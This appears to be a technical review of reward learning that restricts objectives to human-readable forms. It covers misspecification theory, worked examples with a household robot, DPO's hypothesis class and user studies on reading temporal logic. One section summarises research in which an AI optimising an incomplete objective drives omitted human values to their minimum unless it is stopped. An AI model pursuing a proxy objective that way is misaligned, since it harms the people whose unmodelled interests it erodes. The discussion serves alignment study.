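# Restricting Learned Objectives to Human-Readable Forms: Auditability Against Misspecification

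## Learning an objective, and choosing what form it may take

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from what they do or choose, then acts on the result. Researchers turned to it because hand-written objectives tend to go wrong. To have a robot clean a table, for example, someone must express "clean" as a function of the robot's sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that a simple function of this kind often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone.

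A system that learns its objective has to search a set of candidate objectives. Today the candidates are usually neural networks, which store what they have learned as a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell what a network will reward just by reading those numbers. The alternative is to allow only candidates that a person can read, such as logic formulas, decision trees, short programs or lists of written criteria. Someone can then look for mistakes before a machine starts pursuing the objective. However, the readable candidates may not include what people want.

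### A robot that carries cups

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table, with a laptop nearby. The state is the arm's joint angles and the positions of the cup, table and laptop at one moment. An action is the arm's next small movement. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from shelf to table.

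A reward function gives a number to each step, for instance a penalty whenever the cup comes too near the laptop. The return adds these numbers up over a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty ten steps away weighs about a third as much as the same penalty now. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for a policy with a high expected return.

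Bobu and colleagues gave their robot three features of a trajectory: how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how deep the cup goes into a protective sphere around the laptop. The cost of a trajectory, which is its reward with the sign reversed, was a weighted sum of these features, so the robot had to find three weights to learn the objective. The true objective is what the person actually wants, whether or not any three weights can express it.

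### Demonstrations and preferences

One source of evidence is a demonstration. The person guides the arm by hand as it lowers the cup to the table, and the learner looks for reward functions under which that path was a good one. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it works backward from behaviour to reward.

Demonstrations fail when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot produce it, as with a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked contractors to compare two clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which there was no obvious reward function to write down.

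People are not perfectly reliable in either role. The hand on the arm wobbles, and a tired contractor clicks the wrong clip. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, cover both kinds of evidence with a single formula. They treat whatever the person did as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

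In words, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(beta times its value). The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit she always picks the best option. For a demonstration, $C$ contains every trajectory she could have shown. For a comparison it contains just two, and the formula shrinks to

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

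With $\beta = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A clip that scores one point higher wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores three points higher wins 95 per cent of the time.

Only the gap counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes. Comparisons alone cannot establish that an outcome is good in absolute terms. Doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ also leaves the predictions untouched, which is why Bobu and colleagues fixed the overall length of the weight vector. (Writers on language models often use the letter $\beta$ for something else, the strength of a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.)

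The learner can now use the formula to infer the reward function from what the person did. In the Bayesian version, it starts with a degree of belief in each candidate reward function, multiplies each by the probability of the person's behaviour under that candidate, and rescales. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid that has a rug on it. The reward function has three unknown weights, for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Suppose the learner treats the person as fully reliable and shows her two paths to the goal, one of them across the rug. If she picks the path around it, the learner rules out every set of weights that favours going on the rug. Her choice gives no information about the goal weight, because both paths reach the goal. A demonstration of the same path rules out more candidates, because she could also have taken paths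 that never reach the goal.

With large networks, developers usually skip the full calculation and adjust the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Lambert describes the standard method for language models, which is to add a small layer that outputs one number per answer and train the model to score the answers people preferred above those they rejected.

### The hypothesis class

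A hypothesis class is the set of candidate objectives (or policies) that a learner may return. For the cup robot, it is the set of all weightings of speed, table and laptop. The Bayesian calculation can shift belief only among members of the class. Bobu and colleagues write that a designer who picks a class implicitly assumes that some member of it can represent what the person wants.

Neural networks have a hypothesis class too, consisting of everything a network with a fixed layout and fixed inputs can compute as its internal numbers vary. This class is large but limited. When Christiano and colleagues trained reward networks for Atari video games, each network received only the four most recent observations, so it could not represent a viewer's preference about something that had left the screen a minute earlier. Some limits are deliberate. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious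 or Different*, gives the example of convolutional networks, whose designers start from a general network, remove some connections and force others to be equal, so that the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image.

*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* describes the field's default objective as a reward function that gives each step a number based on that step alone, with exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there are natural patterns of preference that no reward function can express. Even allowing every reward function is therefore a restriction, so the choice is always between limited classes, which differ in how much they cover and how well people can read them.

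- Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never pass over the laptop" or "reach the table before letting go". A reward machine does similar work as a finite-state machine that gives rewards according to what has happened so far.
- A reward tree is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the situation, whose leaves hold reward values. A rule list puts such questions in a single if-then sequence.
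- A reward function can also be a short program in an ordinary programming language.
- A programmatic policy is a program in a small, readable language that sets out what to do, with no reward function in between.
- A neural reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgments to output a reward.
- A rubric is a list of written criteria with weights, which a language model scores and a simple sum turns into a reward.

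### Grammar and vocabulary

The designer of a readable class restricts it by choosing a grammar and a vocabulary. The grammar defines how the parts of an objective may combine, such as in a weighted sum, a formula with certain logical operators, or a tree of limited depth. The vocabulary is the set of features or true-or-false propositions that can be used as parts.

In the cup example, the grammar is the weighted sum and the vocabulary is speed, table and laptop. If the person wants the cup kept away from her own body, no grammar can express that, because nothing in the vocabulary refers to her. Suppose instead that she minds a cup near the laptop only when the cup is full, and that the designer has already added a feature for fullness. The vocabulary is now sufficient, but a weighted sum can't make the penalty for closeness depend on fullness. If it penalises each separately, it also penalises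 a full cup on the far side of the room. A decision tree over the same features can express her preference by checking whether the cup is full and then whether it is near the laptop.

Vocabulary is the easier of the two choices to overlook. A very expressive logic can still be useless to someone whose concern has no symbol in it. A symbol's meaning can also be less clear than its name suggests. Designers may write features by hand or have a system learn them from data, and a formula containing the word "fragile" is only as readable as the process that decides whether an object is fragile.

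### Three errors with different cures

The hypothesis class is only one possible cause of a wrong learned objective. The person who wants the cup kept away from her body illustrates class misspecification, because her true objective lies outside the class. More demonstrations, even flawless ones, would not supply the missing feature, so someone has to enlarge the class.

Human-model misspecification is a wrong assumption about how a person's choices reflect what she wants, and it can ruin the result even when the class of objectives contains the right weights. For example, most learners assume that people discount the future exponentially, but behavioural research suggests that a hyperbolic curve fits them better. A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was considering. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this problem and, according to *A Survey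 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), finds that the loss ranges from none to severe depending on the kind of mistake. In comparison data, a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with enough data the usual training method then settles on the closest available Bradley–Terry model. Closeness is averaged over the pairs people compared, so different pairs may produce a different model.

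Researchers have not settled how much a slightly wrong model of people matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward. It also gives conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and in its experiments better models of people consistently led to better rewards. Skalse and Abate find one of the key conditions opaque, and they prove that even a mild mistake about the discount factor, or about how the environment responds to actions, can lead to very large errors. The noisy-choice formula does better than assuming perfect rationality, which tolerates no misspecification. The remedy, if there is one, is a better model of people. Christiano and colleagues made a small improvement of this kind by assuming a 10 per cent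 chance that a contractor answers at random, reasoning that people still make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

A learned objective can also be wrong because there is too little data, even when the class and the model of people are both right. More data fixes this, but only if it is the right data. According to Pukdee and colleagues, how fast scores become accurate depends on how clearly people favour one option over the other and how well the comparisons connect the options. If people compare routes to the left of the laptop only with each other, and routes to the right only with each other, no number of answers will establish whether left beats right, unless the class itself relates the scores of the two groups.

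These errors are easy to confuse because they can look the same to the learner. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may mistake a preference that its class of objectives cannot express for slight noise in the person's behaviour, and that this becomes more likely as the class grows more expressive.

### What a smaller class buys

A smaller, readable class is easier to inspect and needs fewer data, but it can leave out what matters. The saving in data is real and often smaller than one might expect. Wilson states a standard bound which, for a learner that weights $N$ candidates equally and measures error on a scale from 0 to 1, says that after $n$ independent examples

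$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln (1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent, going from a thousand candidates to a trillion roughly triples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee.

A smaller class of reward functions can also remove ambiguity that more data would not. Several reward functions often explain the same behaviour equally well, and Skalse and Abate show that the choice among them is harmless while the robot stays in the environment where it learned but can matter a great deal once it moves to a new one. Some restrictions, such as ruling out rewards that depend on where an action happens to lead, eliminate some of these candidates. Skalse and Abate add that the restricted set must contain the true reward function.

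Wilson thinks hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He advises keeping a very flexible class and giving the learner a mild preference for simple members, so that it chooses complicated ones only when the data require them. In his curve-fitting tests, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty on its higher-order terms matched or beat both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, at every amount of data and on all three problems. This is a strong case against small classes if the aim is accurate prediction.

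The case for a mild preference for simplicity over a hard limit is weaker if somebody has to read the result. Wilson measures simplicity by how far a model compresses, which one can estimate from its file size, but a network that compresses well is no easier to read. A mild preference can also still produce a complex model if the data favour one strongly enough, whereas a search restricted to short formulas always returns a short formula. The main reason to accept a hard limit is therefore that people can read what was learned. Preference-learning methods before 2017 often accepted such a limit by assuming a reward that was linear in hand-coded features, much like the cup robot's. Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks. Their systems learned far more complex behaviour than earlier ones, but from rewards that no one could read.

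## What is learned when the true objective is outside the class

A learner restricted to human-readable objectives will return one even when the person's true objective is not among them. The objective it returns can fit everything the person did and still make a robot do the wrong thing.

### The carpet and the nursery

Suppose a household robot learns from a person which routes she prefers. She dislikes long routes and routes through the nursery, where a baby sleeps. Her true objective is to minimize a route's length, plus 5 if it crosses the nursery. The designer did not think of nurseries, so the robot's hypothesis class contains only objectives that minimize length + *w* × carpet, where *w* is any number and carpet is 1 if the route crosses a carpet and 0 if not.

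| Route | Length | Carpet | Nursery | True cost | Learned cost with *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1, A | 4 | no | no | 4 | 4 |
| House 1, B | 2 | yes | yes | 7 | 5 |
| House 2, C | 2 | no | yes | 7 | 2 |
| House 2, D | 4 | yes | no | 4 | 7 |

In house 1, the nursery is the room with the carpet. The person takes route A, although B is shorter. The learner can explain this choice only if 2 + *w* is more than 4, so it infers that *w* is above 2. Suppose it picks 3. In house 2, the hallway has the carpet and the nursery has a bare floor, so the robot takes route C through the nursery. The true cost of this route is 7, although a route costing 4 was available.

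A more precise estimate of *w* would not help. The robot takes D only if 4 + *w* is less than 2. That requires *w* to be below −2, which would mean the person likes carpet, and her choice in house 1 rules that out.

A larger class could include both features, with one weight for carpet and one for the nursery. It would contain the true weights (0 for carpet, 5 for the nursery), but the choice in house 1 shows only that the two weights add up to more than 2. If the learner starts by treating all pairs of weights between 0 and 10 as equally likely, about a third of the remaining pairs favour D in house 2. The two weights are still equal on average and C is shorter, so a robot that goes by the average takes C, as it would with the smaller class. But if the person once takes D over C, the nursery weight must exceed the carpet weight by more than 2, and the robot then avoids the nursery in both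 houses. In the smaller class, no *w* fits both this choice and the one in house 1.

### Where the regret comes from

Regret is how much of the true objective is lost by optimising the learned one. In house 2 it is 3. Learning theory commonly divides such losses into approximation error and estimation error. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia explain that approximation error depends on the class and not directly on the number of examples. Estimation error comes from using whatever the algorithm returned instead of the best member of the class. The notes give the example of fitting a straight line when the truth is a quadratic curve. The best line for $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1 misses by a sixth at both ends, however many points one collects.

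Enlarging the class cannot raise the approximation error, because the old candidates are still available. It usually raises the estimation error, because the learner must choose among more candidates using the same data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call this the bias-complexity trade-off. Slides from UW–Madison, following Bottou and Bousquet, add an optimisation error for searches that stop before finding the candidate that fits best.

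Reward learning needs one more term. In ordinary prediction, the learner minimises the same kind of error that people later judge it by. A reward learner minimises misfit to what a person did, and people judge it by what the robot then does. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the true objective, and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises it. Among policies that are optimal for some candidate in the class, let $\pi_{\text{best}}$ be the one with the highest $J$. Let $\pi_{\text{fit}}$ be the policy for the candidate that fits best given unlimited data, and $\pi_n$ the policy after $n$ observations. Then

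$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{best}})}_{\text{limits of the class}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{best fit, worse behaviour}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{fit}}) - J(\pi_n)}_{\text{finite data}}$$

More data removes only the finite-data term, which can be negative if a small sample happens to lead to a better objective than more data would. Enlarging the class reduces the loss from the class's limits or leaves it unchanged, but tends to increase the loss from finite data. The middle term can rise or fall.

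The middle term can account for all of the regret. Suppose the robot learns in house 1 and then works only in house 2. The class contains a candidate that produces perfect behavior there, *w* = −3, which makes D cost 1 and C cost 2. The regret of 3 therefore arises entirely because fitting house 1 selects a different candidate, not because of the limits of the class.

### Growing certain of the nearest candidate

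One might hope that a learner with no correct candidate would at least stay unsure. A Bayesian learner generally does not. Over many observations, the winner is the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often the person really makes choice $x$ and $q(x)$ is how often she would make it according to the candidate. The divergence is zero when the two agree everywhere. It is very large when the person often does something that the candidate treats as nearly impossible. With two candidates $q_1$ and $q_2$, the odds in favour of $q_1$ after $n$ independent choices change by a factor of roughly

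$$\exp\big(n\,[D(p \,\|\, q_2) - D(p \,\|\, q_1)]\big)$$

Only the difference between the divergences matters, so the odds can overwhelmingly favour one bad candidate over another. Suppose a person picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and the class holds one candidate that predicts 70 per cent and another that predicts 99 per cent. After 90 choices of A and 10 of B, the odds are about 17 to 1 for the 70 per cent candidate. After 450 and 50, they are more than a million to one. The 70 per cent candidate wins even though it is further from the truth in percentage points, because the other candidate gives each choice of B a probability of only 1 per cent.

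In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that under certain conditions the learner's belief ends up confined to a set of candidates, which he called the asymptotic carrier. If the set holds more than one candidate, belief may keep shifting among them. For example, if a person has a 50 per cent chance of picking A over B on each choice, candidates that predict 40 and 60 per cent are equally far from the truth. The odds between them then depend only on how many more times she has picked A than B. After 10,000 choices a surplus of 100 is unremarkable, yet it gives odds of more than $10^{17}$ to one. The surplus may later reverse, and the learner then becomes just as certain of the other candidate.

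Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to very large classes and worked out how fast belief gathers around the nearest candidate. The speed depends on how much initial belief lies close to that candidate, and it is lower for more complex classes. A learner with a small class therefore tends to become certain of its wrong answer sooner. However, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which starting with some belief near the nearest candidate is not enough for belief to gather there. Much of this theory also assumes independent observations, but successive steps of a demonstration are not independent.

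The learner's stated uncertainty becomes unreliable too. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, consider a learner that estimates an average while wrongly assuming that the data have a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate converges to the true average, but the width of its interval is based on the assumed standard deviation rather than the real one. If the real standard deviation is 3, its 95 per cent interval contains the true average about 49 per cent of the time.

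In the carpet example, the noisy-choice formula with $\beta = 1$ implies that the person takes A in house 1 about 95 per cent of the time. The candidate *w* = 5 predicts exactly the same rate, so its divergence is zero and no amount of data from house 1 can show that the true objective lies outside the class. But in house 2 she would take D 95 per cent of the time, while *w* = 5 predicts that she would take it about once in 1,100 trips.

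### A close fit and bad behaviour

Evidence from both houses can make the robot perform worse. If the learner watches the person equally often in each, with $\beta$ still fixed at 1, house 1 pushes *w* up and house 2 pushes it down by the same amount, so the best fit is *w* = 0. The robot then ignores carpet, takes the shorter route everywhere and crosses the nursery in both houses, with a regret of 3 per trip. With *w* = 5, its regret would be 3 in house 2 and zero in house 1, so the more varied evidence doubles the average regret. This happens because KL divergence penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A candidate that gets one house right is confidently wrong about the other, while *w* = 0 is moderately wrong about both. If the learner could also adjust $\beta$, it would model the person as choosing at random.

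The best fit also depends on which inputs the data cover. A line fitted to $y = x^2$ using only points between 0 and 0.1 predicts about 0.1 at $x = 1$, where the true value is 1. Something similar can happen when language models are trained on preference data. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model, but each version of the language model still implies a reward function, in which an answer scores higher the more its probability has risen since the start of training. A network of fixed size can imply only some reward functions, which form DPO's hypothesis class, and the true reward usually lies outside it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the nearest reward in this class, where nearness is measured by KL divergence weighted by how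 often each pair of answers appears in the data.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the middling answer more likely and the best answer less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the middling answer and the worst one, training raises $\theta$ because people prefer the middling answer, and the average true score falls below where it started. This happens even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, training would lower $\theta$ and make the best answer the most likely. Their proposed remedy adds variables to the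 class, and in their tests on real language models it agreed with held-out human preferences more often than plain DPO did.

A gap in the class does not always hurt performance. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes a system that infers another agent's reward from its behaviour, and warns that in continuous environments the inferred reward is "only as good as the chosen basis", meaning the set of features. But one of its tests fixed three weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, and performance barely changed, because the agent's behaviour hardly involved those features. An error in the reward for something a robot has not encountered has no effect until the robot encounters it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a method that comes close to the expert's performance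 on the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward, but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The soft preferences that Wilson recommends would help the household robot here. Suppose its class includes the true cost, but with an initial probability a million times smaller than that of *w* = 5. Evidence from house 1 cannot distinguish the two. In house 2, each time the person takes D, the odds shift towards the true cost by a factor of about a thousand. After two such choices the two are roughly equally probable, and after three the true cost is favoured by about a thousand to one. If the designer had excluded the true cost from the class, the robot could not have learned it from any number of choices.

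### What a restriction can remove

In an appendix, Skalse and Abate work out when restricting the set of reward functions removes ambiguity that more data would not.

Two rewards are indistinguishable if they lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the robot learns. Skalse and Abate prove that removing candidate rewards from the class never increases this ambiguity and may reduce it. A class with one member has no ambiguity. Without a restriction, under many standard models of human behaviour, every reward function has an indistinguishable partner that leads to very different behaviour after even a tiny change in the discount factor or in how the environment responds to actions. Two restrictions show how a smaller class can avoid these negative results.

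One possible restriction is to allow only rewards that depend on the state and the action, and not on what happens next. For example, if a door opens on half of all pushes, a reward of 1 for every push and a reward of 2 for every push that opens the door both average 1 per push, so the learner cannot tell them apart from behaviour in that house. In a house where the door opens nine times out of ten, they average 1 and 1.8. The restriction removes the ambiguity by excluding the second reward from the class. But if the person wanted the door open, the second reward was the correct one, and the learner is left with the first.

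The other restriction is to allow only rewards that pay for a single transition, such as a point for the moment the cup touches the table. This removes an ambiguity called potential shaping. Take any reward and give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$. Then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for each state $s'$ that the robot enters and subtract $\Phi(s)$ for the state it leaves. Over an endless trajectory the additions cancel, apart from one term:

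$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

$\Phi$ changes the total reward of every route from the same starting point by the same amount, so the person's behaviour gives no information about $\Phi$. With a different discount factor, the terms no longer cancel, and the two rewards can favour different routes. Two rewards that each reward only one transition never differ in this way. Such rewards are also very easy to read, but few people have objectives that involve only one transition.

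These gains require the true reward to be in the restricted set and the learner to always return a member of that set. Even then, Skalse and Abate find the overall picture "mostly unchanged". A method that cannot tolerate some error in its model of the person usually still cannot after the restriction, unless the restriction stops the error from affecting the data. Some plausible restrictions achieve little. For example, a learner might consider only rewards of one fixed overall size, to avoid rewards so close to zero that they barely affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that a set containing every reward of that size still includes pairs that produce almost identical behaviour but encode opposite preferences, because potential shaping can make up the required size.

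They also suggest a probabilistic version of the argument. If the true reward is simple with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and the learner returns a simple reward whenever one fits, then any guarantee that holds for simple rewards holds with at least that probability. For a designer who restricts rewards to a readable class, the corresponding figure is the probability that the class contains the true reward. In the carpet example, leaving the nursery out of the class removes the ambiguity between carpet and nursery, but it does so by excluding the true reward.

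### Optimising part of what matters

The household robot could lose at most 3 per trip, because each house had only two routes. The loss may be much larger if the system has many ways to change the world. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective for as long as it can.

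If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true objective is the sum of the four. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each value at 5. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, the total rises at first, then drops to about 14.1 as those two reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The same happens whichever two attributes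 the designers choose.

This loss is moderate, but their main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. If a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The first condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses. The theorem covers every objective that increases in the attributes it mentions, so choosing better weights does not prevent the loss. In the regret formula, the loss comes from the limits of the class. The result also assumes that nobody changes the objective or stops the robot.

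If the robot can hold the omitted attributes fixed, any gain on its objective can be a real gain. The person can also replace the objective at regular intervals, but if the robot may waste resources without limit, her only safe move is to switch it off at once. If it instead reduces omitted attributes only to increase ones in its objective, then listing the attributes she currently cares about most guarantees some improvement close to the current state. She has to revise the list before the robot moves too far from that state. A readable objective may therefore be good enough even if it lists only a few attributes, as long as she updates it in time.

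*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on this model and finds that even an objective that includes every attribute people care about can lead to catastrophe under some conditions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an objective that mistakenly adds a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward once but then commits the system to a long stretch with little reward, whereas a system that stays at the intermediate step earns a small reward continuously. A system that maximises its average reward therefore stays at that step and never reaches the goal.

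### Wrong about the person, with the right class

Separate research on errors in the model of the person has more encouraging results. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves that the error in the reward can be far larger than the error in the model, but the proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The paper also proves that the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, assuming, roughly, that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. This guarantee covers the reward's weights but not the robot's later performance, because some environments magnify small errors in a reward.

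Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a framework for determining exactly which errors a model of the person can tolerate. The noisy-choice model, for example, still ranks policies correctly if the learner has the wrong value of $\beta$. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes paying more. In simulations with random errors of this kind, the median regret was zero. The worst losses came when the robot assumed the person had turned down an excellent option she never had and also overlooked some options she did have.

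Nearly all of these results assume that the class contains a suitable reward. The peanut study gives the true reward some probability from the start. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the demonstrator to be slightly mistaken about the task and shows that the learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour, but it requires some reward in the class to explain that behaviour. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) drops the usual assumption that the learner can copy the expert, but still assumes that the true reward is in the class. Before relying on these guarantees, a designer who restricts a learner to short formulas or small trees needs some reason to think that what people want can be written that way.

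## What people can check in a readable objective

The household robot's learned objective, length + 3 × carpet, is about as easy to read as an objective can be, but it is wrong because it leaves out the nursery. Whether the owner notices the omission before the robot wakes the baby depends on how she checks. Auditability is how well a person, with stated tools and time, can find out what an objective rewards and where it is wrong.

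Someone checking the robot's objective has four options. She can read the formula, or calculate the value it gives to particular routes. She can let the robot minimise that value and watch where it goes. She can also have a computer prove that a statement about the objective holds in every possible house.

She can see from the formula exactly how the robot trades carpet against distance. But the formula has no term for the nursery, and she notices the gap only if she is already thinking about the nursery. She can also ask for the costs of routes, which helps if she picks the right ones. In house 1, the route she prefers has the lower cost, so nothing looks wrong. The route through the nursery has a lower cost than the one she wants only in house 2. Watching the robot also reveals the problem only in a house like house 2, but she doesn't have to think of the route herself.

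A computer can prove that a property holds in every house, for example that the robot never crosses a carpet to shorten its path by less than 3 units. But someone has to define "nursery" before the computer can check whether the robot ever crosses one, and by then that person has already noticed that the objective leaves nurseries out.

People can also query a neural reward model and observe its behavior, and researchers have tools for inspecting a network after training. Restricting objectives to a readable form mainly lets people read the objective itself, and it often makes the objective's properties easier to prove.

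### Reading a formula

Some of the most direct evidence on reading comes from signal temporal logic, which makes timed statements about measured quantities. For example,

$$G_{[0,30]}(d > 1) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(\text{flag})$$

means that at every step from 0 to 30 the distance $d$ to the nearest opponent is more than 1, and that at some step in that period the agent is at the flag. $G$ stands for "globally" and $F$ for "finally".

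Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched research from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that called such specifications interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. Three cited social science in support, but none of them used it in its method.

Siu and his co-authors then tested 62 adults using a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, which do not move. Each participant saw 30 of 60 cases, each with a map and a specification that constrained how blue could move. Participants chose among three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan meets it and still loses. The third answer would be correct if, for example, a specification sent blue to the flag but did not require it to come home.

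On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33 per cent. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every specification would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants approved specifications more often than they rejected them, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. Checking this way would tend to miss omissions, because a formula that leaves something out will usually still allow plenty of good behaviour.

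The experiment also tested two easier formats. One translated the symbols into indented English text, and the other arranged the conditions as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but neither format improved accuracy significantly. Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. They scored somewhat higher, but were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and length had no significant effect within that range.

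Part of the trouble is that people misread the operators. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. Linear temporal logic has similar operators but no clock times. They tested students from two years of an applied logic course, and researchers who had met the logic before. When translating formulas into English, the two groups of students got 23 and 24 per cent wrong and the researchers 15 per cent. They made more mistakes when writing formulas from English, where both groups of students got 47 per cent wrong and the researchers 28 per cent.

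The formula "$x$ until $y$" guarantees that $y$ eventually happens, but half of one group of students and nine of the eleven in the other showed signs of thinking that it need not. Other people believed that $x$ has to stop once $y$ begins. Without an "always", the formula "if red is on, it is on again three steps later" applies only to the first moment of a sequence, but readers often took it to apply throughout. Leaving out "always" was also the most common mistake in writing formulas. If a robot's rule is "if a person is near, move slowly", without an "always", the robot has to obey it only at the first step, and a reader who assumes the "always" is there will not notice the mistake.

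These misconceptions may help explain why the English text made so little difference in the capture-the-flag experiment. "Red is on until green is on" is a fair translation of the formula, but it doesn't make clear whether green ever has to come on.

### Training and support for readers

Teaching probably helps people understand individual formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 further answers in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Students who had only a textbook got 48 per cent of their descriptions of formulas wrong, compared with 16 per cent for students who had attended lectures. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. Experts at a symposium on the subject got 20 per cent of their descriptions wrong and 34 per cent of the formulas they wrote. They got only 8 per cent of answers wrong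 when asked whether a given sequence satisfied a given formula.

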